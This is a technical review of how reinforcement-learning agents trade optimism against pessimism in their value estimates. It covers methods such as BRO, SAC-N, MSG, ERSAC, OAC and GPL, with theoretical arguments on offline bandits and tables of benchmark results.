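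Layer normalisation reduced overestimation more than taking the minimum did, and more than two methods that adjust the amount of pessimism during training. Spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input, did too. Adding pessimism usually lowered performance in agents that already used such techniques or that periodically reset their networks.

Nauman and colleagues found that the minimum was effective for locomotion in DeepMind Control but harmful for manipulation in MetaWorld. Layer normalisation was essential for the simulated dogs in DeepMind Control but did poorly on MetaWorld, where spectral normalisation worked better. An engineer therefore cannot assume that one normalisation method will replace the minimum on every task.

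In *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024) built BRO, an agent based on SAC that does not take the minimum of its two critics. Its critic has about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times the usual size. BRO uses layer normalisation, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and periodic resets. Both the critic and the main actor train on the mean of the two critics' estimates, so β is zero for both. A second, optimistic actor collects the data.

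BRO outperformed the leading alternatives on 40 tasks, with ten runs per task. To see which parts mattered, the researchers changed them one at a time on ten of the tasks. The three most damaging changes were restoring the minimum, shrinking the critic and training less often on each piece of experience. The mean did not increase overestimation, and its advantage over the minimum was greatest early in training and for smaller critics. The largest critic tested, with 26 million parameters, also benefited less from most of BRO's other techniques.

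A comparison on the dog tasks shows how much the mean depends on the network. The researchers ran BRO with three network designs and recorded the average value estimate during training.

| Network | Final return | Average value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 167 | 120,000 |
| Spectral normalisation | 73.5 | 154 |
| BRO's own design, with layer normalisation | 763.5 | 58 |

Rewards in these tasks are at most 1 per step and γ is 0.99, so no true value can exceed 100, ignoring SAC's bonus for randomness. The plain network's estimates are more than a thousand times too high, while those of BRO's own design are plausible. Overestimation is only part of the problem, because the agent with spectral normalisation scored worse than the plain one despite far lower estimates.

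Later work on humanoid robots fits this pattern. *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) trained a version of TD3 on many parallel simulations without layer normalisation, and found that the minimum generally worked better than the mean. It recommended choosing between the two for each task. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) added layer normalisation and found that the mean worked better for both FastTD3 and FastSAC. The agents in the second paper also differed in other settings and controlled more of the robot's joints, so normalisation may not explain the whole reversal. Their policies transferred to physical humanoid robots, so the advantage of the mean is not limited to agents that only run in simulation.

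FlashSAC limits the build-up of errors by bounding the size of the critic's weights, internal signals and training updates, and by making only two updates for every 1,024 new steps of experience. Kim and colleagues report that it beat strong alternatives across more than 60 tasks. They explain this result in terms of the agent's repeated training on its own estimates, the same process that makes overestimation grow.

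*QF3* (2026) replaces FastTD3's actor with a more flexible one but still keeps its two critics and their minimum. When learning to follow velocity commands, it came within about 4% of FastTD3's final reward in the same ten hours. The comparison changes only the actor, so it shows that the minimum still works but doesn't test whether the agent needs it. An engineer who adds normalisation to an agent with pessimistic targets therefore has good reason to test k = 0 again.

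## Which attitude is best when no new data can be collected?

An optimistic agent that keeps collecting data corrects its mistakes, because the payouts from an overrated option enter its data. Suppose instead that a hospital uses its past records once to choose between two treatments and never updates the choice. If the chosen treatment looked good only because its few patients were lucky, later patients get a worse treatment than the records suggested, and the estimate stays too high. A bonus for uncertainty encourages the agent to gather information, but here nobody will use that information.

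When an agent can't collect new data, the usual reason for optimism no longer applies, but that does not establish that pessimism is better. The agent still has to choose an action, and the one it knows little about may be the better one.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied this choice in bandits. The dataset contains some number n of rewards from each arm, and the agent must pick one arm for good. Regret is the gap between the true means of the best arm and the chosen arm, averaged over the datasets that chance could have produced. The agent picks the arm with the highest

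average reward + α/√n

where α is positive for an optimist, zero for a neutral agent and negative for a pessimist. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and σ matches the standard error of the average, α is the same as the weight β.

### Two datasets with opposite answers

In both datasets below, arm 1 has 100 samples and an accurate average. Arm 2 has one sample, which is lucky in the first dataset and unlucky in the second. Each agent's choice is in bold.

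| | First dataset, arm 1 | First dataset, arm 2 | Second dataset, arm 1 | Second dataset, arm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at α = −1 | **0.5** | −0.1 | **0.1** | −0.9 |
| Score at α = 0 (the average) | 0.6 | **0.9** | **0.2** | 0.1 |
| Score at α = +1 | 0.7 | **1.9** | 0.3 | **1.1** |
| True mean | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In the first dataset, only the pessimist chooses correctly, and the other two agents lose 0.3. In the second, only the optimist chooses correctly, and the other two lose 0.6.

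The rewards hardly affect what the pessimist and the optimist do. The adjustment is 0.1 for arm 1 and 1 for arm 2, a difference of 0.9. The pessimist therefore takes arm 2 only if its one reward beats arm 1's average by more than that, and the optimist takes arm 1 only if its average beats arm 2's reward by more than that. In practice, the pessimist picks arm 1, the familiar arm, and the optimist picks arm 2. Which does better depends mostly on whether familiar arms tend to be good.

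### Equal in the worst case

The minimax criterion compares rules by their largest regret over all problems with the same sample counts. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a worst-case regret below a constant times 1/√n_min, where n_min is the number of samples from the least-tried arm. They also prove that optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules all come within a logarithmic factor of this limit, as long as α is not too large in either direction.

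The proof idea is short. With k arms, every average lies within

m = √(2 ln(k/δ) / n_min)

of its true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. If α is in the permitted range, the adjustment moves each score by at most another m, up or down. Every score is then within 2m of the truth, so the winning arm can be at most 4m worse than the best one. The sign of α makes no difference to this argument.

The guarantee is weak for small datasets. True means lie between 0 and 1 in this setting, so regret cannot exceed 1. For two arms, Xiao and colleagues' bound drops below 1 only when the least-tried arm has more than about 208 samples, and it is still about 0.21 at 10,000 samples. With one sample from arm 2, as in the two datasets above, the bound is above 1 and rules out no outcome. The three attitudes can perform very differently on a given problem even though they share this guarantee.

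### No rule is best on every problem

Lai and Robbins's 1985 limit for online bandits applies to each problem separately, and a single algorithm can approach it on all of them. Xiao and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can be the best on every problem in this sense.

An example with two arms shows why. Suppose arm 1 has 400 samples and arm 2 has 100, each reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and one arm's mean reward is 0.2 higher. At α = −2, the pessimist lowers its estimate for arm 1 by 0.1 and for arm 2 by 0.2, which favours arm 1 by 0.1. The optimist, at α = +2, favours arm 2 by the same amount. The table gives the probability of choosing the worse arm.

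| Better arm | α = −2 | α = 0 | α = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1, with 400 samples | 0.4% | 3.7% | 18.6% |
| Arm 2, with 100 samples | 18.6% | 3.7% | 0.4% |

Any rule that does better in one row does worse in the other. If the two rows are equally likely, the neutral agent makes the fewest mistakes on average. So with two arms and no idea which is better, neither optimism nor pessimism is justified.

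More data make the relative differences larger. With four times as many samples from each arm, the neutral agent's error falls to about 0.017% and the pessimist's error when arm 1 is better falls to about 0.0004%, so the ratio between them rises from about 10 to about 45. Xiao and colleagues prove a related result about regret. For any algorithm, there are problems on which its regret, divided by that of the best minimax-optimal algorithm for the problem, grows without limit as data accumulate. This means no algorithm is best on every problem, but since both regrets can be tiny, it doesn't imply that the wrong attitude adds much regret.

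### Which kind of dataset is more common?

Xiao and colleagues next derive regret bounds that depend on which arms have many samples. The pessimist does well if at least one good arm has many samples. The optimist needs a good arm for which every worse arm has many samples, because a large bonus can lead it to choose a poorly sampled bad arm. The neutral agent needs both conditions to hold for the same good arm.

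The pessimist's condition is much easier to meet when there are many arms. Suppose m of the k arms, picked at random, have unlimited data, and the rest have one sample each. The pessimist's bound depends on the best of the well-sampled arms, and the optimist's on the worst of the others. The optimist therefore has the lower bound only if all m well-sampled arms are worse than all the rest. Exactly one of the possible selections has this property, so the pessimist has the lower bound with probability at least

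1 − m!(k − m)!/k!

This is 1/2 for two arms with m = 1, 5/6 for four arms with m = 2, and 251/252 for ten arms with m = 5.

The formula gives how often the pessimist has the better bound, but not how much reward it gains. Suppose ten arms have true means of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. Five of them, chosen at random, are well sampled, and the other five have been tried once each. A strongly pessimistic agent picks the best of the well-sampled arms, whose true mean averages about 0.92. A strongly optimistic agent picks whichever of the other five gave the highest reward. If those rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the true mean of its choice averages about 0.65.

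Xiao and colleagues measured actual regret in simulations. With 100 arms, pessimism did best when the data came mostly from the best arm or the tenth-best arm. Optimism did best when the best arm, or the top ten, had very few samples and all the others had many. With two arms, optimism and pessimism were each best on half of the problems. As the number of arms grew, with a half or a quarter of them well sampled, the share of problems on which pessimism was best quickly approached 1.

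In these simulations, the well-sampled arms are chosen at random. Real records come from doctors, drivers and engineers who usually try to choose well, so good actions are overrepresented, which helps the pessimist further.

The exception is a dataset from someone who systematically avoids a good action. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) gives the example of a machine that passes through ten states of wear. A risk-seeking operator replaces it only once it reaches state 9, a risk-neutral one at state 7 and a risk-averse one at state 6. Even long records from the risk-averse operator contain little about running a worn machine. If running the machine for longer is better, a pessimistic agent trained on these records is likely to miss this.

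### A criterion that favours pessimism

Pessimism is also clearly best by one standard. Suppose each arm's true mean lies within a known margin of its average, and the pessimist picks the arm with the highest lower limit (average minus margin). That arm's true mean is at least its lower limit, which is at least the best arm's lower limit. The best arm's lower limit is at most two margins below its true mean, so the pessimist loses at most twice the best arm's margin compared with choosing the best arm. If the margin is 2/√n, where n is the number of samples, and the best arm has 10,000 samples, the loss is at most 0.04, however many rarely sampled arms the dataset contains.

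The same steps show that the optimist loses at most twice the margin of the arm it picks. This is a good guarantee online, because each try of an arm shrinks its margin, but offline the margins never shrink, and the bonus makes the optimist favour arms with large margins.

Xiao and colleagues turn this difference into a criterion by dividing an agent's regret by the error a good estimator would make in predicting the best arm's value, even if it knew which arm was best. This error is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of samples from the best arm. By this measure, the pessimist's worst case grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the total number of samples. For some sequences of datasets, the worst cases of the optimist and the neutral agent grow faster.

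The criterion reverses the order of the losses on the two datasets whose arms have either 100 samples or one. In the first dataset, the best arm has 100 samples and an error of about 0.1, so the optimist's loss of 0.3 counts as 0.3/0.1 = 3. In the second, the best arm has one sample and an error of about 1, so the pessimist's loss of 0.6 still counts as 0.6.

The criterion penalises an agent only slightly for missing good actions that the data barely describe. Someone who accepts this criterion has a reason to be pessimistic, but someone who cares only about the reward lost does not. Xiao and colleagues conclude from the result only that pessimism is useful when the dataset is informative about the best choice.

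### Many policies and little data

In tasks with many steps, the options are whole policies, and there are far more of them than any dataset can cover. With ten states and four actions in each, there are already over a million policies that assign one action to each state. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* bases a case for pessimism on this fact.

The argument starts from a bound on the regret of any agent that picks the option with the highest estimate:

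regret ≤ lowest value of (shortfall + underestimate) + largest overestimate

The shortfall is how much worse an option is than the best one. The first term is small if even one good option has a fair estimate, but the last term is small only if no option has an estimate that is much too high.

Suppose three policies are worth 10, 8 and 3, and their estimates are 6, 7.5 and 9. The agent picks the third and loses 7 compared with the best policy. If the third estimate were correct, the agent would pick the second policy and lose only 2, even though it would still underestimate the best policy by 4. Reducing overestimates is therefore often worthwhile even if it causes more underestimates.

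The paper then argues that real tasks have many bad policies and few good ones, and that the values of most policies are uncertain because data are expensive. A neutral agent will probably overrate several uncertain policies and pick one of them. Since good policies are rare, the one it picks will probably be bad. This argument is plausible for typical tasks, but it isn't a theorem.

The benefit shows up in the paper's bounds. Let p be the amount of pessimism, from 0 for a neutral agent to 1 for one that subtracts its full uncertainty. If the policy that produced the data falls 0.05 short of the best and has an uncertainty of 0.1, and the most uncertain policy has an uncertainty of 5, the regret is at most

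0.05 + (1 + p) × 0.1 + (1 − p) × 5

This is 5.15 at p = 0 and 0.25 at p = 1. The bound is always best at full pessimism because it describes the worst case, but the paper notes that the best setting is generally between the two extremes.

A pessimistic agent can also outperform one that imitates the data. If a dataset contains a few expert demonstrations and many random actions, an imitator copies the random behaviour too, whereas a pessimistic agent can learn that the expert's actions lead to high rewards.

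This advantage depends on measuring uncertainty. Many offline algorithms instead penalise a policy for departing from the recorded behaviour, even when the data show what would happen. This penalty does not shrink as data accumulate, so such an agent may not find the best policy even with unlimited data.

### Taking the lowest of many critics

Many deep agents use an ensemble of critics in place of sample counts. Overestimation bias especially harms these agents offline, because they collect no new experience that could correct it.

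SAC-N, which An, Moon and two co-authors proposed in 2021, extends the two critics of SAC to N. As Chenreddy and Delage describe it, the agent uses the lowest of the N estimates both to compute the critics' training targets and to train the actor. The number of critics therefore determines how pessimistic the agent is. Increasing pessimism this way takes a lot of computation because it requires many more critics. If the estimates are independent and normally distributed, going from ten critics to a hundred moves the average minimum only from 1.54 to 2.51 standard deviations below the mean.

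The same researchers designed EDAC to achieve the effect with fewer critics. Suppose two critics assign a value of 5 to a recorded action, and the actor proposes a slightly different action, 2 units away. If both critics' estimates rise by 1 per unit, both give 7, and taking the minimum imposes no penalty. If one rises and the other falls by 1 per unit, they give 7 and 3, and the minimum is 3.

EDAC therefore adds a term to the training loss that penalises critics when their estimates respond in the same way to a change in the action. The term uses the cosine similarity between the critics' gradients with respect to the action, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The critics must still fit the recorded actions, so the extra disagreement appears mainly away from the data, where the agent needs it.

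### When pessimistic targets raise an estimate

SAC-N trains all its critics towards the same target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, show that shared pessimistic targets can push an estimate above the one that a neutral agent would have. Their proof concerns extremely wide neural networks, for which the result of training has a simple form. The estimate of network i for an action outside the data is

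dᵢ + a weighted sum of the training targets

Here dᵢ is what remains of the network's random starting values. It averages zero over the ensemble, and its spread is the disagreement about that action. The weights are the same for every network and depend on how the action relates to the recorded actions.

Some of these weights can be negative. For example, if a straight line passes through two points at x = 0 and x = 1, its height at x = −0.8 is 1.8 times the height of the first point minus 0.8 times the height of the second. Lowering the second point by 1 therefore raises the line at x = −0.8 by 0.8.

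A pessimistic target can also raise the score of an unfamiliar action. Let F be a familiar action and U an unfamiliar one, and suppose the target for F has a weight of −0.8 in the estimate for U. If the critics' estimates of what follows F have a spread of 1, then with γ = 0.9 and β = −1 the shared target for F falls by 0.9, and every critic's estimate for U rises by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the critics' estimates for U have a spread of only 0.1, subtracting it leaves the score for U 0.62 above the neutral estimate.

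With independent targets, each network trains on its own estimate, so overestimating what follows F makes a network underestimate U, and underestimating it has the opposite effect. The mean for U stays the same, but its spread grows to √(0.1² + 0.72²) = 0.73 if the two sources of error are independent, and the score for U falls by that amount.

For the general case, let C be the table of weights and d the list of leftovers for all the next actions in the data. Repeated training passes their effects back through

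M = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …

The two methods then subtract different penalties from the same neutral estimate:

independent targets: the spread of (M × d)

shared targets: M × (the spread of d)

The second line follows from using a shared target, which adds the same number to every network's estimate and so leaves the spread of d the same in every round. Each round subtracts that spread again and passes the accumulated penalty back through γC. With independent targets, each network passes back its own errors, and the agent measures the spread only at the end. That spread can never be negative, but the penalty in the second line can be if M contains negative numbers.

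If M contains only positive numbers, shared targets are instead usually too pessimistic, because their penalties add up step by step, as UCRL2's bonuses do.

### From small problems to benchmarks

Ghasemipour and colleagues looked for the negative penalty in 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 25 steps, 60 input dimensions, and random states, actions and rewards. After discarding those on which training might diverge, they found at least one action with a negative penalty in 221 datasets. The fault is therefore easy to produce, but results from such small, artificial datasets don't show how often it affects real tasks.

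In a second problem, a point moves along a line from −1 to 1 and earns a reward near the right end. The researchers removed all data between −0.33 and 0.33 and evaluated a policy that always moves right by 0.1. Uncertainty should be high to the left of the gap, where the policy still has to cross it, and low to the right. Sixty-four networks with independent targets produced this pattern.

Shared targets gave a similar lower bound in this case, so the fault does not always matter. The theory also did not fully match how the networks behaved. Disagreement collapsed in very wide networks set up as the theory requires, although more ordinary networks showed the expected pattern.

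The algorithm Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG) trains each critic on its own neutral target and applies pessimism only to the actor, with β = −4 or −8. It can also lower the values of the actor's actions relative to those of recorded actions. This penalty helps when the dataset covers only a narrow range of behaviour, because the critics then have little data on other actions.

The most demanding test used an offline version of AntMaze. The data show the robot running along arbitrary paths, and the agent has to combine pieces of them into a route between opposite corners of the maze. It receives a reward only at the goal. A score of 100 means the robot always reaches the goal. IQL was the strongest earlier method in most of these mazes.

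| Maze and dataset | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 87.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Small, diverse | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| Medium, play | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

The gains are largest in the large mazes, where the bigger ensemble also matters most. The IQL scores come from its original paper, and the MSG scores are the best of eight settings for each maze. Choosing a setting by its score requires trying policies in the maze, which an engineer with only a fixed dataset may be unable to do.

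The agents failed completely on the medium and large mazes when shared targets replaced the independent ones, a change of two lines of code. This result supports using independent targets, but it does not show that negative penalties caused the failure. Excessive pessimism could also have caused it. If the critics disagree by 0.1 at every step, a weight of −4 in the targets eventually lowers the values by about 40 at γ = 0.99.

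On simpler locomotion tasks, the comparison is less clear. Using μ + βσ as a shared target did worse than using a single critic. The paper's main text reports that the shared minimum of four critics performed as well as MSG, but its appendix reports that the shared minimum did much worse. With 64 critics, the shared minimum lost performance on seven of twelve datasets, while MSG did not.

An ensemble of 64 independent critics trains at about a ninth of the speed of a single critic. To reduce the computation, Ghasemipour and colleagues tried ensembles whose members share most of their parameters. One version with 64 members ran at 88% of the speed of a single critic. These ensembles did well on the locomotion tasks but failed in the mazes with most settings.

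### Replacing the minimum with a set

Chenreddy and Delage address a different weakness of SAC-N, which is that it takes the lowest estimate for each action separately. Suppose one critic assigns two actions values of 8 and 2, and another assigns them 2 and 8. SAC-N assigns both actions a value of 2, although neither critic gives both a low value. A policy that takes each action half the time has a value of 5 under both critics, but SAC-N assigns it 2.

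Their framework, Epistemic Robust Soft Actor-Critic (ERSAC), describes what the agent considers plausible as a set of value lists, each with one value per action. The agent scores its policy by the worst list in the set. If the set is a box that contains every combination of the critics' estimates, the result is SAC-N. The convex hull contains only the critics' own lists and mixtures of them, so the agent uses the single critic with the lowest value for the whole policy. An ellipsoid around the mean gives

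μ − (radius × σ)

where μ and σ are the mean and the disagreement of the critics' values for the whole policy. This is the rule μ + βσ with β equal to minus the radius.

| Policy in the example | Box (SAC-N) | Convex hull | Ellipsoid with radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each action half the time | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The convex hull differs from the box only when the policy is random, because then errors about different actions can offset each other. Consistent with this, Chenreddy and Delage found that agents using the box became less random during training than the others.

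They tested the sets on data from risk-seeking, neutral and risk-averse policies, with 10% random actions. In the table, 0 is the score of a random policy. A score of 100 matches the optimal policy on the first two tasks and the risk-neutral data-collecting policy on the last two. Each figure is an average over the three kinds of data. The ellipsoid covers 90% of the critics' value lists.

| Task | Recorded steps | SAC-N | Convex hull | Ellipsoid |
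|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | 10 per state | 84 | 86 | **90** |
| Machine replacement | 100 per state | **97** | 96 | 95 |
| River Swim | 10 per state | 47 | 58 | **60** |
| River Swim | 100 per state | 96 | 97 | **98** |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 1,000 | 76 | 74 | **79** |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 10,000 | 96 | 98 | **100** |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 1,000 | 69 | 74 | **97** |
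| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 10,000 | 93 | 99 | **101** |

The ellipsoid helps most with little data, and the differences largely disappear with more. Its biggest gain is 28 points on LunarLander, but the hull adds only 5 of them, so offsetting errors between actions cannot explain most of the gain. The amount of pessimism may matter more. On the machine replacement and River Swim tasks, an ellipsoid covering all of the critics' lists usually did slightly worse than one covering 90%, perhaps because a few extreme critics made it too large. A comparison with μ + βσ for each action separately, at a well-chosen β, would help separate the two explanations.

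Even a good form of pessimism did not always beat the policy that produced the data. With 1,000 steps from a risk-averse policy on LunarLander, the ellipsoid scored 97 and SAC-N scored 67, compared with 78 for the policy itself. With 1,000 steps from the neutral policy on CartPole, every agent scored between 70 and 73 while the policy itself scored 100, so imitating it would probably have been better.

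A version of ERSAC replaces the ensemble with a single epistemic neural network. If the network's output depends linearly on its random index, the agent can calculate μ and σ without drawing samples. This version did about as well as the ensemble on CartPole and LunarLander and needed much less computation. It was among the three best methods in each of five Atari games, although IQL, an older method, did better in one of them.

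ERSAC still trains all the estimates towards a shared pessimistic target, the practice that Ghasemipour and colleagues criticise. Chenreddy and Delage acknowledge that this training can collapse the estimates to a single value unless something preserves their diversity, such as early stopping or a random prior. They did not test MSG on these four tasks, so it is unclear whether a better-shaped set can make up for shared targets.

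## Can an agent combine the attitudes or choose its own weight?

TD3 and SAC need to explore because they collect their own data, but they train on the lower of two critics' estimates. Ciosek and colleagues showed that training on the lower estimate conflicts with exploration. An actor that maximises this estimate moves away from actions on which the critics disagree, and those are the actions whose values are most uncertain.

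Ciosek and colleagues call this problem pessimistic underexploration. Suppose the lower estimate has a false peak at some action. The actor moves towards the peak and narrows its random variation around it, because actions on either side score lower. The agent then rarely tries the more distant actions that would correct the critics. SAC's bonus for random actions keeps the variation from shrinking to zero, but it does not make the agent explore more where the critics are wrong. Ciosek and colleagues plotted the lower estimate in six randomly chosen states of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and found this pattern in one of them. The plots show that the problem occurs, but not how often or how much it reduces the agent's reward.

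SAC and TD3 also waste some of their exploration because they add random variation equally in all directions. An actor changes gradually, so if it has been moving left, its earlier versions have already tried the actions on its right, but half of the new variation still goes to those actions.

### Optimistic Actor-Critic

Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC) keeps a pessimistic actor for learning but shifts its actions when it collects data. At each step, it does the following:

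1. The actor proposes a normal distribution of actions with centre m.
2. The agent calculates the slope of μ + 4.66σ at m, which shows how the optimistic score changes with the action.
3. It moves the centre in the direction in which the score rises fastest relative to the actor's own variation, keeps the spread unchanged and draws an action.
4. It stores the result. The critics later train on the lower estimate and the actor on μ − 3.65σ.

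The shifted centre is

m + c × Σg / √(gᵀΣg)

where g is the slope, Σ describes the actor's variation in each direction, and c sets the size of the shift. For an action with one dimension, this moves the centre by c standard deviations, to the right if the slope is positive and to the left if it is negative. The length of g cancels out, so the weight of 4.66 affects only the direction of the shift.

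For example, suppose the critics value the action m at 6 and 4. If the action increases by one unit, the first estimate rises by 1 and the second falls by 1. The mean stays at 5, but σ grows from 1 to 2. The lower estimate falls from 4 to 3, so the actor learns to choose smaller actions. But the optimistic score rises from 9.66 to 14.32, so the agent explores larger ones.

The automated search that set OAC's weights also set the shift to c = 6.86 standard deviations. Two normal distributions whose centres are that far apart hardly overlap, so the agent mostly collects data on actions that its actor would almost never take. For a version that trains four times per step instead of once, the search gave a smaller shift of 3.69.

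Ciosek and colleagues tested OAC on five simulated robots. It did somewhat better than SAC on Ant and about as well on Walker, and its results on Cheetah varied too much to support a conclusion. The clearest gain was on Humanoid, which they had not used for tuning. With four training updates per step, OAC scored 5,033 ± 147 and SAC 4,586 ± 117 (90% confidence intervals). This comparison slightly favours OAC, because they also tuned how quickly its target critics update.

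To find out whether optimism caused the gain, they shifted the exploratory actions in the direction that raises the lower value estimate instead of the upper one. Using the upper estimate worked better on Humanoid, but only slightly better or no better on the other robots. Any gain on those robots may therefore come mostly from shifting the actions at all, rather than from optimism.

Tasdighi and colleagues later ran OAC with its published settings five times on each robot, for a million steps per run. It scored lower than SAC on four of the five robots, including Humanoid (5,390 against 5,503). This weakens the case that OAC's form of optimism reliably helps, although the scores varied too widely between runs to show that OAC is worse.

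### Two actors

OAC uses only the slope at the actor's current proposal, so it cannot learn a separate exploratory behaviour that takes many steps to pay off. A second actor can, and BRO also uses one to collect data. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Decoupling Exploration and Utilization*, built a version of TD3 with two actors and five critics, called OPARL. The optimistic actor collects data and relies on the highest of the five estimates. The pessimistic actor relies on the lowest, which also goes into the training targets:

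r + γ × (lowest of the five estimates for the pessimistic actor's next action)

If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest and lowest of five estimates correspond on average to weights of about +1.4 and −1.4.

Every 20,000 steps, OPARL copies the parameters of one actor into the other, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction, which matters for reproducing the method. The paper's algorithm copies the optimistic actor into the pessimistic one, so the agent periodically adopts its exploratory behaviour as its main policy. The paper's explanation of this step describes the reverse, which would periodically restart exploration from the cautious policy.

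Yang and colleagues tested OPARL on 18 tasks from the DeepMind Control suite. After a million steps, it had the highest average score on 14 of them, including two ties. It averaged 806 over all tasks, compared with 774 for SAC and 751 for TD3. Three tasks (a pendulum and two swimming robots) account for about 86% of the gain over SAC. The SAC scores come from an earlier paper. OPARL also has more critics than TD3, although the researchers report that optimistic exploration improved performance only when combined with pessimistic training.

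### Separate weights for the targets and the actor

An agent can also keep a single actor and give it a different weight from the one in the training targets. Tasdighi and colleagues' algorithm, Utility Soft Actor-Critic (USAC), does this with two settings. Each setting κ lies between −1 and 1 and produces the score

μ + g(κ)σ, where g(κ) = ln(1/(1 − κ²)) / (√2 κ)

and g(0) = 0. The formula comes from treating the critics' estimates as draws from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one, and applying an exponential utility function to them. In practice, it converts a bounded setting into an unbounded weight β. A κ of −0.83 gives β = −1, a κ of 0.5 gives 0.41 and a κ of 0.99 gives 2.80.

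The researchers tried three weights in the targets, from −1 to −0.25, with five weights for the actor, from −2.80 to +2.80. They ran each combination three times on each of five robots. They then compared the best pair with USAC's default, which uses −1 in both places, and with SAC. The table shows average returns over five runs.

| Robot | Best weight in targets | Best weight for actor | Return with best pair | Return with −1 for both | Return of SAC |
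|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −1 | −2.80 | 5,158 | 5,139 | 4,756 |
| Cheetah | −0.25 | −0.41 | 11,736 | 11,024 | 10,763 |
| Hopper | −1 | +0.41 | 3,442 | 3,194 | 3,185 |
| Humanoid | −1 | −1 | 5,602 | 5,602 | 5,503 |
| Walker | −1 | 0 | 4,530 | 4,525 | 3,757 |

The best pair beats SAC on every robot, but most of that advantage does not come from separate weights. With −1 in both places, USAC uses the minimum of two critics, as SAC does, but scores 20% higher on Walker. This gap must come from chance or from other differences between the two programs. Choosing the best pair raises the default's return by at most 8% (on Hopper) and by almost nothing on Ant and Walker.

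The search's clearer result was that overestimating values consistently went with lower returns, while underestimating them did not necessarily do so. This supports a negative weight in the targets but does not settle the actor's weight, which fits the weights that Werge and colleagues' agents learned.

### Choosing a weight from the agent's scores

A search like the one for USAC requires many training runs on each new task. An agent could avoid this by adjusting the weight as it learns. Tactical Optimism and Pessimism (TOP), a 2021 algorithm based on TD3, treats the choice of weight as a bandit problem with two arms. It picks one of two weights and applies it to both the targets and the actor. The feedback for that choice is

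return of this episode − return of the previous episode

Positive feedback makes the agent more likely to pick the same weight again.

TOP weights the sample standard deviation by either 0 or −1. With two critics, this is equivalent to weighting σ, as defined here, by 0 or −1.41. TOP's "optimistic" option is therefore neutral, and its pessimistic option is more pessimistic than taking the minimum. If the critics predict 3 and 7, TOP uses either 5 or 2.17.

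The feedback is a weak signal. If a lucky episode earns 1,300 and the episodes before and after it each earn 1,000, the weight used in the lucky episode gets feedback of +300 and the weight used in the next gets −300, even if neither affected the result. A weight can also improve the critics without raising the return until many episodes later, when the agent may be using the other weight. If each episode lasts 1,000 steps, the agent gets only 1,000 signals in a million steps. Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan (2024), in *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic*, add that the method becomes less effective as the number of possible weights grows.

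When Tasdighi and colleagues tested TOP, it beat TD3 on three of five robots, with a large gain on Hopper (3,367 against 1,986), but it did much worse than TD3 on Cheetah (7,311 against 10,570).

### Adjusting the penalty to cancel bias

Generalized Pessimism Learning (GPL), by Cetin and Celiktutan, aims for accurate targets instead of higher returns. It trains the critics towards

r + γ(μ − kD)

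where D is the average absolute difference between pairs of critics and k is a penalty that the agent learns. For two critics, k = 0.5 gives the minimum.

To adjust k, the agent needs an estimate of the bias in its targets. GPL compares each target with the critics' current estimate for the recorded action:

B = target − current estimate

It assumes that the current estimate is right on average, because the actor did not pick the recorded action to exploit the critics' latest errors. The target uses an action that the current actor does pick, so it is more likely to be too high. The update is

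new k = old k + (learning rate × average B)

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and two critics value the next action at 4 and 6. Then μ is 5 and D is 2. With k = 0.5, the target is 1 + 0.9 × (5 − 1) = 4.6. If the current estimate is 4, B is 0.6 and k rises. If the current estimate is 5, B is −0.4 and k falls. The agent already calculates these differences to train its critics, so the adjustment adds almost no computation and can happen at every training step.

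Cetin and Celiktutan added GPL to SAC, along with more critics and more training per step. On Humanoid, the agent reached a score of 5,000 within 100,000 steps, more than nine times faster than SAC. In a fairer comparison, which used the same agent and changed only how k was set, learning k worked better than fixing it at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 and brought the value estimates closer to the agent's actual returns.

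The final k, averaged over the three best runs on each robot, was 0.86 for Humanoid, 0.53 for Ant and 0.34 for Walker. On the scale where the minimum of two critics is −1, these penalties correspond to weights of about −1.7, −1.1 and −0.7. New agents with k fixed at these values performed almost as well as GPL on Humanoid and Walker by the end of training. Much of the benefit therefore comes from finding a suitable penalty for the task, although GPL still did best overall and found that penalty within a single run. However, GPL adjusts k slowly, and when k started far from its final range, it often had not settled by the end of training.

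### What the comparison with TOP shows

Cetin and Celiktutan also replaced GPL's update with TOP's bandit and left the rest of the agent unchanged. On Humanoid, where learning was unstable without a heavy penalty, the bandit quickly settled on one and performed as well as GPL. On Walker and Ant, which do best with moderate penalties, it performed much worse than GPL. They attribute this to slow, noisy feedback and to the weak connection between immediate gains in returns and good long-term learning.

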